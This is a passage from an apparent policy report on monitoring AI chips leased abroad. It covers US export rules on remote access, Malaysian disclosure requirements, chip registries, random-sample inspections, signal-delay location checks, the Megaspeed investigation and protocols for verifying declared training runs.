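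A separate provision requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It applies whatever the chips are for, so ByteDance's recommender exemption wouldn't by itself allow new chips into Malaysia. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved recipients. The other law firms don't list it, and Holland & Knight is probably referring to the arrangement BIS had already made for the country in July.

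Companies with American headquarters can receive chips in the five countries without this license if the supplier files monthly reports. If a server maker delivered 10,000 B200s to Oracle in Johor in January 2027, it would have to report the delivery by the first business day of February. The report would list the parties and their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the destination, the product, its export classification and TPP, the quantity and the date. An auditor could add up these reports to get a good count of new American-owned chips in the five countries, but the count would omit chips installed earlier, such as those at Oracle's site in Batam. The reports also don't have to include serial numbers, so an inspector couldn't match a report to particular machines.

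Oracle's American headquarters wouldn't exempt the delivery from section 744.24. If ByteDance were going to use more than 333 of those B200s, the server maker would still need a license. BIS might then have a license file covering ByteDance's access and a monthly report covering the hardware. It is unclear whether the monthly report would have to list ByteDance as an additional end user.

### A disputed reading of the old rule

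BIS also says that the 2023 rule has always covered some leases. Under that rule, exporters need a license for chips that are "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now interprets this to include a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data center's total computing. It says companies that shipped chips for such a site without a license should disclose this voluntarily.

The two tests can give different results. If ByteDance used 15,000 of the 40,000 B200s at one site, it would pass the older test because it used less than half the chips, but it would exceed the new threshold by a factor of 45. If a Chinese company used all of a 300-chip site, it would be under the new threshold but fail the older test. If Tencent uses all 5,000 chips at Datasection's site near Osaka, the lease fails both tests, although the industry widely regarded such leases as legal when companies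 signed them.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and they do seem inconsistent with the agency's earlier advice that cloud services were outside the regulations. Voluntary disclosures would help a verifier because they could show who used large clusters before anyone was checking. But disclosure could expose a company to penalties, so one with a reasonable argument that it did nothing wrong may prefer to keep quiet.

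BIS's authority to issue the new rule is also in some doubt. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control cloud access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it when BIS issued the rule. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule. If a court struck down the duty to keep these records, or a later administration repealed it, that would undermine any agreement that relied on them.

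### Nvidia's limit and Malaysia's disclosure rules

Nvidia reportedly refuses to sell to operators that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. This resembles BIS's reading of the 2023 rule, except that Nvidia's limit applies to an operator's whole business and BIS's applies to the data center. An operator with 10,000 B200s could rent 4,900 to Chinese firms and stay within Nvidia's limit, but it would exceed BIS's new threshold almost 15 times over. An operator above Nvidia's limit could also get under it by adding other customers, without renting fewer chips to Chinese firms.

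To enforce the limit, Nvidia has to know how much each operator rents to Chinese companies, so it may have a better overview of these leases than any government. But this information is private, and Nvidia can stop collecting it or change the limit at any time. Nvidia also has a financial interest in some operators, including Aolani, so a verifier would want to compare its figures with another source.

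Malaysia is starting to collect its own information. Since July 2025 it has required companies to get a permit and give 30 days' notice before they export or transship American AI chips. In November 2026 the trade minister said data centers would also have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

Together, these records could give a rough national total. If companies declared imports of 100,000 chips and obtained permits to send 10,000 out again, about 90,000 should still be in Malaysia. At 2 kilowatts each, they would draw about 180 megawatts under load. A much lower figure would suggest that many of the chips were idle or gone. But chips smuggled out would not appear in the permit records, and neither imports nor power use would reveal the tenants. Malaysia would have to add customer names to its records to count chips by user.

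The US rule gives Malaysia a reason to do that. Commerce says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions, among other measures. It will also consider a country's own export controls when deciding on licenses for the five countries. A government that can show who uses its data centers should find it easier to keep getting chips.

### Whether to control remote access at all

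The main argument for the rule is consistency. The United States doesn't allow Blackwell chips into China, but a Chinese company that leases 36,000 of them in Malaysia can train much the same models as it could with the chips at home. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to keep remote computing in third countries from becoming a way around limits on physical shipments. If ChinaTalk's estimate is roughly right, remote access supplies more than a third of the computing available to China and is a bigger gap in the controls than smuggling.

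Critics can answer that rented chips are the easiest for the United States to watch and switch off. The operator is outside China, depends on American suppliers and can cut off a tenant immediately. If the rule drives Chinese developers back to clusters in China, the US government loses that leverage, along with whatever its intelligence agencies were learning.

It is unclear how much intelligence is at stake. Before November, operators had no general duty to tell BIS about their Chinese tenants, and cloud companies mostly said that they didn't monitor workloads. The public evidence suggests that the United States was giving up a chance to learn more rather than a working surveillance system. The intelligence agencies may know more, but they haven't published anything that would settle the question.

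A related worry is that the rule will lead Chinese companies to switch to Chinese chips sooner, which would cost American firms sales and help Huawei and others improve. China was already pushing its companies toward domestic suppliers, so the rule may speed up the switch but is unlikely to be its main cause. Chinese chips still lag behind Nvidia's for training large models, so the rule could slow Chinese developers down for some time. The rule also limits the supply of Chinese chips by making it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

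China could retaliate. Its ministries have objected to the rule, and it could apply strong pressure by restricting exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic components, as it did in 2025. Trump could also presumably trade the rule away at a later meeting with Xi. The administration released it three days before the two met, and Reuters noted in *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Trump often makes punitive technology threats before such meetings. But Reuters also described the Commerce Department as scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling, and that pressure would make concessions harder.

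The rule was about two weeks old in early December, and existing leases had until February, so there was no good evidence yet on where Chinese developers would go. The argument for control seems strongest if BIS refuses most licenses for large training clusters and Chinese companies can't replace the clusters. If they can do so within a year or two, the United States will have given up its leverage and a chance to see what they were doing.

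BIS decides license applications under section 744.24 case by case, so it could also approve a lease on condition that the tenant disclose how it uses the chips. This would be a small version of the chips-for-disclosure trade that Baker and colleagues suggest. None of the law firms mentions such a condition in its analysis, and the current politics don't favor it.

### Using the records for mutual verification

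For the United States, an auditor could learn much about who uses what computing abroad from these records. The auditor could calculate a tenant's training capacity from the tenant's share of a site and the number of chips, which are in customer checks and license files, and the chips' peak speed, which comes from the TPP. The result would be an upper limit on what the tenant could have trained, because the auditor would know when the chips arrived but not their utilization or how many hours the tenant used them.

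China would not receive this information. BIS collects it for the US government, and US law generally keeps license applications confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them serves the national interest. Even if the secretary agreed to share a summary, China couldn't tell whether it was complete. China would also know that BIS had gathered the data to restrict Chinese companies.

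The records cover American computing abroad even less well. The monthly reports concern five countries, which don't include Canada or Finland, so Meta's site in Alberta, Anthropic's planned lease in Nova Scotia and Google's project in Finland would generate none. The November rule also requires no license for their chips as long as they don't serve companies from the listed countries. The AI Diffusion Rule might have filled part of this gap with its notices and company-wide limits, but the November rule formally abolished it. A Chinese negotiator could fairly object to an arrangement that described ByteDance's foreign clusters in detail and omitted most of Meta's.

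Chinese chips are another gap. The United States claims that its export controls cover some of them, and in May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world "risks violating" its rules. But the warning didn't create a register of Ascend chips, and it gives an operator in Malaysia a good reason not to tell an American official that it has any. If Alibaba fills its Malaysian data centers with Chinese chips, a record based on American exports will become less complete every year.

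Developers could also move their computing out of the record by taking smaller leases at unlinked sites, returning to chips in China, or renting from data centers in the United States, where section 744.24 doesn't apply. Renting in the United States would make verification easier, since the US government can inspect the building, but Chinese companies seem to have avoided American data centers for much the same reason.

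The records would be more useful if a verifier could compare them with declarations from China. ByteDance could declare its foreign leases to the Chinese government, which would pass the list to the verifier, and the operators could submit the customer files that they now keep for BIS. If ByteDance declared 20,000 chips in Malaysia and Aolani's files showed 36,000, the verifier could investigate the difference. Companies would need protection from penalties for the leases they declared. Otherwise ByteDance and Aolani would have the same reason to omit a lease, and a match between their records would be weak evidence that the records were complete.

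## Finding and counting chips in a third country

If ByteDance declared 36,000 chips in Malaysia and Aolani's customer files gave the same number, a verifier still couldn't be sure that the chips were there. Both companies might have taken the figure from their contract, which sets out what Aolani promised to install. The verifier would need evidence of the hardware itself, and there are five main ways to get it:

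| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who must cooperate | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and customs records | Invoices, delivery addresses, border declarations | How many chips should be in a country | Chip designer, server makers, customs agencies | Billing address may differ from destination |
| Serial-number registry | Each chip's number, owner and site | A list of chips to look for | Chip designer, server makers, owners | Chips sold before the registry began |
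| Random inspection | The list and a few hundred checks | Whether a large share is missing | Operator and host state | Covers only the day of the visit |
| Signal delay | A signed reply from the chip | Its greatest possible distance from a server | Chip designer and operator | Stolen keys, chips that don't reply |
| Satellite, heat and power data | Images, grid and meter readings | Sites worth inspecting and their rough size | Nobody for images; utilities for meters | Small sites resemble other industry |

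### Sales and customs records

US investigators already use sellers' records to trace chips abroad. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for possible export violations, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026).

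Invoices are a poor guide to where chips are. Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its revenue to Singapore, but the country uses only about 1 percent of the chips, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the vast majority of advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destinations without entering the country. Presumably many buyers have their purchasing offices in Singapore.

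If both percentages refer to Nvidia's worldwide sales, and chips cost about the same everywhere, then 21 of every 22 chips billed to Singapore are in other countries. A verifier who located chips by billing address would overstate Singapore's stock by a factor of 22 and understate the stock of Malaysia and other destinations. Using delivery addresses instead would correct most of this error. It would be just as wrong to assume that the 21 chips in other countries were smuggled. Wong also said that his government knows exactly how data centers in Singapore deploy their chips, so its best records cover only a small part of what Nvidia bills there.

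Customs records also have gaps. Malaysia requires permits for advanced American chips that leave the country but not for those that arrive, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. Its trade ministry therefore has a more specific record of lawful departures than of arrivals.

### A registry of serial numbers

Inspectors would need a record of individual chips, not just a national total, to know which machines to look for. In a chip registry, the manufacturer would record each chip's serial number at the factory, and each owner would report when it sold, moved or scrapped the chip. The verifier would then have a list of the chips that should be in each declared building. If 1,000 declared chips left Johor and 1,000 others arrived, the total would stay the same, but the verifier could detect the swap by checking serial numbers.

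Scher and Thiergart propose first establishing where chips are, either through self-reports and inspections or by monitoring the factories. Security cameras or signals from the chips would then show whether they had moved. Starting at the factory is easier, but it is too late to do that for the chips that Chinese developers already rent, which ChinaTalk estimates at about a million H100-equivalents. Inspectors would have to visit those chips where they are installed to record their initial locations.

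The registry would also need constant updating, because technicians replace failed chips and a cloud company can go bankrupt and sell its machines. A missing chip might be out for repair, so the verifier would need repair records and a deadline for reporting moves. Otherwise, it would spend much of its time investigating broken hardware.

### Counting by random sample

An inspector doesn't need to examine all 36,000 chips. The operator hands over its list before the visit, the inspector draws serial numbers from it at random after arriving, and the operator has to show those chips. The chance of drawing at least one missing chip is:

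chance = 1 − (1 − missing share)^(number of chips checked)

If 1 percent of the chips are missing and the inspector checks 300 at random, the chance of discovering at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The table gives other cases for the same cluster.

| Share missing | Chips missing | Chance with 60 checks | Chance with 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36 | 6% | 26% |
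| 1% | 360 | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 1,800 | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 3,600 | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

At 40 percent utilization, 360 B200s would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, and 3,600 would need 36 days. A team that checks 300 chips would almost certainly notice a loss large enough to complete that training run in 36 days. In a cluster ten times as large, the team would still have a 95 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent loss with 300 checks, but that loss would be 3,600 chips.

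The formula only works if the inspector draws chips from the whole list. Checking all 288 chips in four racks would be quicker, but it could easily miss a gap concentrated in a few racks. If five complete racks out of 500 were missing, four racks drawn at random would include one of those five only about 4 percent of the time, whereas 300 serial numbers drawn from the full list would include a missing chip 95 percent of the time.

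Sampling from the list of declared chips can't reveal chips that the operator never declared. To find those, the inspector also has to pick machines on the floor and look up their numbers in the registry. The inspector should read each chip's identity electronically, because a label or a server case is weak evidence of what is inside. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that US prosecutors, in a case filed in March 2026, allege that the defendants deceived inspectors. No court has ruled on the allegation.

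### Location by signal delay

Between visits, the chips themselves could supply evidence. A trusted server sends a chip a random number. The chip signs it with a private key, a secret number stored in the hardware, and sends back the result. The server checks the signature and measures the time between question and answer. No signal can travel faster than light, so:

greatest distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

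The division by two is there because the signal travels both ways. Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its answer after 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most this far away:

300 × 5 ÷ 2 = 750 kilometers

Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and an answer from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The chip answered faster than that, so it is not in China. It could be in Singapore, anywhere in Peninsular Malaysia or in much of Sumatra. The method can rule out distant countries, but it is poor at distinguishing neighbors, and no realistic measurement could separate a data center in Johor from one just across the strait in Singapore.

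The test can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer, because signals in glass fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to sign. A delay of 20 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 3,000 kilometers from the server. That range includes southern China, but the result is no evidence that the chip is there. The verifier could narrow the range by repeating the test and keeping the shortest delay, or by using a closer server.

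The main security problem is that someone could extract a chip's private key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who did so could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, and they think chips probably need better protection against tampering before an agreement could rely on them. If the keys are secure, signal delay has an advantage over paper records, because the American and Chinese governments could each run a server in Singapore and time the same chips, so neither would have to accept the other's measurements.

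Nvidia has begun to deploy something similar for its own purposes. Its Fleet Intelligence software estimates where chips are by combining readings from them with network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers could indicate which country a chip is in. Customers have been able to use the software since May 2026. By early November, Nvidia was requiring it of Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted to become official partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds based outside the United States to install the software.

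The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about a fifth of what the UAE may import in a year under its 2025 agreement with Washington. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalty for operators that don't comply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia has given no timetable and hasn't specified how its audits will determine where chips are. The number of chips covered is evidence that operators can install the software on many chips, but it doesn't measure how often the software would detect a chip that had moved.

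The software works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but Hopper chips, the oldest of the three, cannot prove cryptographically that they are genuine. The H100s that ByteDance has used in Malaysia since February 2025 are Hopper chips, so a verifier would have to rely more on inspections there.

When the software was voluntary, Jacobs doubted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it would do much against smuggling, since an operator could decline to take part. The new requirement weakens that objection for companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia, but it doesn't help with a chip whose owner never installs the software. If there is also a registry, a registered chip that stops replying goes on the list for the next inspection.

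### Searching for undeclared sites

A registry and its inspections cover only declared buildings. To find undeclared ones, the verifier has to look for large loads of power and heat. Commercial satellites can resolve objects smaller than a meter, which is enough to identify specialized cooling units and watch equipment arrive, according to Wasil and colleagues. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, already uses satellite images to check what governments report and plan its visits.

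A cluster the size of ByteDance's would draw about 72 megawatts at 2 kilowatts per chip. If the power per chip could be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5 kilowatts, a 72-megawatt reading would fit any number from about 29,000 to 48,000 chips. Power data can therefore show that a large data center exists, but not that a tenth of its chips have been removed. The data also cannot be used to count chips that are not switched on. A cluster of 5,000 chips would draw only 10 megawatts, as many factories do.

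The United States and Russia promised in the START nuclear treaties not to interfere with each other's monitoring, and Wasil and colleagues think that similar commitments would make satellites more useful for monitoring AI. In third countries, the host state would have to make this promise. The UAE is considering underground halls to protect its data centers from drones, and it is unlikely to give up that protection so that American or Chinese analysts can monitor the sites by satellite.

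Banks and employees might notice signs of undeclared computing that satellites can't detect. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments could require banks to flag unusual purchases of AI hardware, and could pay and protect insiders who report undeclared sites. An American program gives whistleblowers who report securities fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. A similar program for AI would need to protect a technician in Johor as well as one in California, and protection in Johor would again depend on the host country.

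Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking chips rather than hunting for hidden buildings, because few companies make the chips and many small sites might be able to work as one large data center. This seems right for Nvidia's products. But the verifier would still need to do some searching, since that is the only way to find a chip that never entered the registry.

### The checks on Megaspeed

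The case of Megaspeed is the best public test of what inspections abroad can establish. The company was founded in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. According to Tom's Hardware, the nonprofit research group C4ADS has linked it to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases.

A BIS official visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data center in September 2024. *The New York Times* later reported that officials were concerned to find some Nvidia equipment still in its boxes, and that they suspected other chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence (carried by the Lebanese site Tayyar as *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*). Boxed chips are hard for an inspector to interpret because an operator that is still building a data center would have them too.

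In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the same month. The US Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), so the visit evidently didn't settle the matter. When the two departments published this timeline on 16 November 2026, they announced no charges against Megaspeed and did not explain Nvidia's decision.

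A week earlier, Bloomberg had reported that deliveries to Megaspeed differed by about 50,000 chips from what Nvidia had told the US authorities, according to a Ukrainian summary, LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier for the hypothetical chips, 50,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about six days, so their location matters. But the discrepancy could come from late entries or different definitions, and it doesn't show that any chip went to China.

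Megaspeed denies any illegal transfer. It claims that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of violations, according to Mint's *Jensen Huang controversy*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also said that his company studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips. The Malaysian ministry objected to Megaspeed's account, saying that the ministry's visits were routine monitoring and that it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix.

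These statements can all be true, because finding every chip on a list shows only that those chips were present that day, not whether the list was complete. An outside auditor could learn much more by comparing the serial numbers that Nvidia counted with those on every invoice, including invoices for indirect sales. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead what it calls a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census would be more convincing if someone not paid by Megaspeed could repeat part of it.

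Chips can also move for ordinary reasons. In April 2026, Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended its contract and gave its 68.4 megawatts of power capacity to another customer, according to Tom's Hardware. That is enough power for about 34,000 chips. A registry would have to record where each chip Megaspeed had installed there went next, however many there were.

The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six companies from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its trade blacklist on 23 November, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). An official said the six companies had links to Megaspeed. Megaspeed now needs approval to receive American exports and is unlikely to get it. The listing reflects the government's view of the risk, and no court has found that the company broke the law. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and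 six people over whether servers that passed through the city-state to Malaysia then went elsewhere, contrary to the declarations. Malaysia is reviewing whether chips left its territory improperly.

On 27 November, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data center connected to Megaspeed's founder (carried by The Straits Times as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*). The evidence came from loan filings, which fits Wasil and colleagues' idea of financial monitoring. One company had offered a GB300 rack as collateral and listed its serial number, and the other had described a GB200 server.

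Bloomberg entered the serial number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made the rack. Gigabyte declined to reveal who had bought it or when, so Bloomberg could not trace it further. A registry that included buyers would have shown who bought it. The second company had also disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips, but not their serial numbers, which made them harder to trace.

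Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware to the site. The company that pledged the rack confirmed that it provides services to Megaspeed, but describes the relationship as "ordinary commercial cooperation". The documented Blackwell hardware also provides little computing power. A rack of 72 B200s would need about five years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, and a GB300 rack isn't fast enough to change the conclusion. The filings are good evidence that restricted hardware reached China, but they can't explain a discrepancy of 50,000 chips.

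### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The committee's version would require the Commerce Department to introduce location verification for advanced AI chips and manufacturers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The department would also study further safeguards against theft and misuse.

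By 11 November the Senate had included the bill in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had not endorsed the bill. On 4 December the journalist Maggie Eastland reported, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose approval they needed had agreed to include it in the final defense package. Both chambers still had to pass the package, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

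Eastland describes a somewhat looser requirement than the committee's. Chips sent abroad would need either location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. An operator might meet this requirement with good records and regular counts, without any signal from the chip. Either tracking or monitoring would help a verifier, though a rule for chips sent abroad may not cover those already there.

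An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking chips was untested and might be technically impossible. Nvidia's own software, which estimates the country a chip is in, has made it hard to defend the claim that tracking might be impossible. The claim that it is untested still has some merit, because estimating a chip's location is easier when the customer wants the software to work than when the customer doesn't.

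### Privacy, security and sovereignty

Operators can reasonably object that tracking software collects more than locations. Jacobs notes that Nvidia's software also records how busy the chips are, how much memory bandwidth they use and how well the links between them perform. A competitor could learn a lot about a developer's work from that data. But an inventory needs only each chip's identity and how long it takes to respond, and a verifier could accept a location accurate to within several hundred kilometers instead of an address. For inspections, the operator could deposit an encrypted list of serial numbers and unlock only the entries that the inspector draws.

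Chinese tenants, and perhaps host governments, may suspect that software from an American chip company could let the US government switch off their machines. Nvidia says that its software only reads data, that customers install it themselves and can inspect its code, and that its chips have no remote off switch. Published code is fairly good evidence of what the software does, but it can't prove what is in the chip. A precise map of data centers would also help an attacker, which has been a clear concern for operators in the Gulf since the Iranian strikes of March 2026. This risk is another reason to use coarse locations and to keep the registry away from the governments' militaries.

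Host states object to foreign officials enforcing foreign law on their territory. Singapore and Malaysia have said that they don't enforce other countries' export controls, and Malaysia insists on conducting its own checks under its own law. But Wong has offered to facilitate American checks in Singapore, and Singaporean officials were present at the Megaspeed visit in June 2025. A joint team lets the host keep control of the visit. Including Chinese inspectors as well would make such a team harder to arrange, and the host's law would determine whether any inspector could insist on entering.

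### Chinese-made chips abroad

Most of these methods depend on Nvidia, which has no records of the chips that Huawei and other Chinese companies design. American customs data don't cover shipments from China to Malaysia, the Chip Security Act targets American exports, and Nvidia's software can't locate a Huawei processor.

The Chinese government would have to supply the missing part. Huawei could register its chips' serial numbers as Nvidia would, and inspectors at the chip factories could estimate production to check that the list was complete. Wasil and colleagues propose such inspections, but they would require China to open one of its most sensitive industries to foreigners. As a weaker substitute, the verifier could compare China's export records with the host's import records, though Chinese and Malaysian statistics on server trade do not match, which suggests the comparison would be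 rough.

Most of the roughly 904,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese-designed chips are presumably in China. If 5 percent were abroad, they would amount to about 45,000 H100-equivalents, more than half the capacity of the 36,000-chip cluster planned for ByteDance in Malaysia. Random inspections and power readings work just as well on these chips as on Nvidia's. Measuring signal delay would also work if the chips could sign a reply, but the United States would have to trust keys made in China, just as China would have to trust the keys in Nvidia's chips.

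## Establishing who used a cluster and for what

Even if inspectors find all 36,000 chips that Aolani declared in Malaysia, the verifier still has to learn which developer used them and whether the agreement allowed the work. Aolani's customer files should mostly settle who the tenant was. Establishing what the tenant computed is much harder, because the best evidence is its code, data and model, which it won't want to show anyone.

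### Identifying the customer

An operator usually has four kinds of evidence about a customer: the legal name on the contract, the ultimate parent company, the lease terms and the source of the payments. The name and the parent are enough to link the lease in Norway to ByteDance, but may not be enough to link the reported lease in Japan to Tencent, because the contract there is with an intermediary.

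The terms of the lease can then raise suspicion. A small reseller with no AI researchers has no obvious use for 5,000 chips, so an operator should ask who will really use them. Baker and colleagues include "sanity checks" of this kind among their supplementary methods, giving the example of a large AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. These checks take little effort, but they raise questions without proving who used the chips or for what.

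Banks can sometimes trace a customer whose identity is hidden in the contract. In the early 2010s, a bank's report of suspicious activity led US authorities to uncover an international bribery scheme and seize over $100 million, according to Wasil and colleagues. But they warn that companies could hide behind shell corporations, and foreign leases make that easier. A Singaporean subsidiary might pay the Malaysian cluster's rent to a holding company in the Cayman Islands, and no single country's regulator would necessarily see both accounts.

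Even when complete, these records only show which company pays for the chips, and a different company may be using them. A tenant could sublet its chips or let a partner's engineers log in. The verifier therefore also needs the operator's account records, which should show who could start jobs, when the jobs ran and where the results went. But if the tenant manages its own machines, the operator may know little more than when the chips were busy.

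If a forbidden run were discovered, the tenant and the operator would each have a reason to blame the other. Baker and colleagues suggest settling this by requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations. They should notice a violation on their own premises sooner than an international verifier would, so failing to report one could indicate complicity. This inference seems fair only if the operator had the means to notice. An operator that supplies only space and power could miss a training run of any size without being complicit.

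### Checking a declared job

Baker and colleagues want organizations that use thousands of AI chips to declare their code, data and finished models, along with technical records such as how busy the chips were. For a cluster abroad, the check could work like this:

1. The tenant declares a job, for example a 30-day training run on all 36,000 chips. It keeps the files and tells the verifier only what the agreement requires, such as the dates and the amount of computing.
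2. The tenant commits to its declaration by sending the verifier a hash of every file. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from it, but changing a single number in the file produces a different hash, so the tenant can't substitute another model later.
3. While the job runs, trusted devices record what the chips are doing. They might sample the data that passes between machines, hash the data that enters and leaves the building, or measure the electric current.
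4. The verifier picks segments of the job at random. The tenant sends the files for those segments to a secure computing facility that both sides trust. The facility repeats the calculations and compares the results with the declared ones.
5. The verifier uses compute accounting to check that the declared jobs explain nearly all of the cluster's chip-hours.

The verifier receives only hashes, chip-hours and a report of whether each repeated segment matched. In the example, the verifier could establish from these that the run used about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below a cap of 10²⁶. The verifier wouldn't see the model's weights or learn its design.

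The facility doesn't need to repeat much of the work. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of detecting misreporting in 0.1 percent of records, however many records there are. A verifier that only had to enforce a cap could use fewer checks. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP disguised as declared work would take up about 4 percent of the Malaysian cluster's time over 90 days, and 74 random segments would have a 95 percent chance of including part of it. If each segment was one minute of work by the whole cluster, 500 similar chips could repeat all 74 in about four days. Longer segments would require more recomputation, while shorter ones would require the tenant to save its model's state more often.

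These odds hold only if repeating a segment always exposes a false record. Baker and colleagues warn that a tenant might be able to fabricate results for work it never did, so the facility would need further tests, which are still an open research problem. Honest results also vary slightly, because different chips and software round numbers differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a protocol that accepts results within a numerical tolerance, designed for customers who pay another company to train or run a model. The protocol divides training into blocks that separate machines can check at the same time, so a larger facility could check more of them. But a customer mainly worries that its supplier will skimp on the work, and a government hiding a training run would be a far more capable opponent.

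Answering users' requests involves an enormous number of small jobs, so checks on inference have to be fast. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes proofs that take milliseconds where earlier ones took minutes, although they don't cover training. In one version, two servers do the same calculation, and the check works as long as at least one is run honestly. That could suit the United States and China if each ran one server, since they are unlikely to conspire to hide a violation.

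### Six layers of evidence

Repeating declared work is only one source of evidence. Data centers in third countries create a different problem for each of the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose:

| Layer | Evidence about a job | Main problem abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed certificates that link a model to its code and data | China has to trust signatures from American chips |
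| Network taps | Samples of the data that machines exchange | The operator's other customers may use the same network |
| Physical sensors | Power, heat or electromagnetic readings | Neither rival controls the building |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from employees | Two or more countries have to protect them |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Each employer and government can refuse |
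| National intelligence | Human sources and intercepted messages | The host state may treat the work as spying |

The verification layers that rely on people need the least new technology, and developing a large model involves so many people that it is hard to keep secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. But when a cluster is leased, the people who know what it is computing work for a different company from the people who run the building. A technician in Johor could report that a data hall was unexpectedly busy but probably wouldn't know why. ByteDance's engineers would know, but the ones in China would have to inform on their employer while living under a government that might be involved.

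Certificates from the chips would give the most exact account of a job. Some of the necessary features already exist, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used them to test a model confidentially in a pilot project with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a determined government. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in comparable security technologies from Intel and AMD. A hardware flaw usually can't be repaired after manufacturing, and they calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

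*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a scheme that relies mainly on separate equipment. Simple monitoring devices would be installed in data centers, and confidential tests would run in another data center that both sides have verified. In 2025 they judged that rules on data-center computing could not yet be verified, but could be after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. The scheme should therefore still work if tenants spread their leases across several countries, provided that all the sites have the devices.

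Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about a secure processor that could be attached to an AI chip and compare the chip's memory with the declared job. They thought in late 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They expected most other methods to need years of research, but argued that physical access, such as inspections, could often make up for missing technology. In Malaysia, physical access depends on Aolani and the Malaysian government.

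### What power readings can reveal

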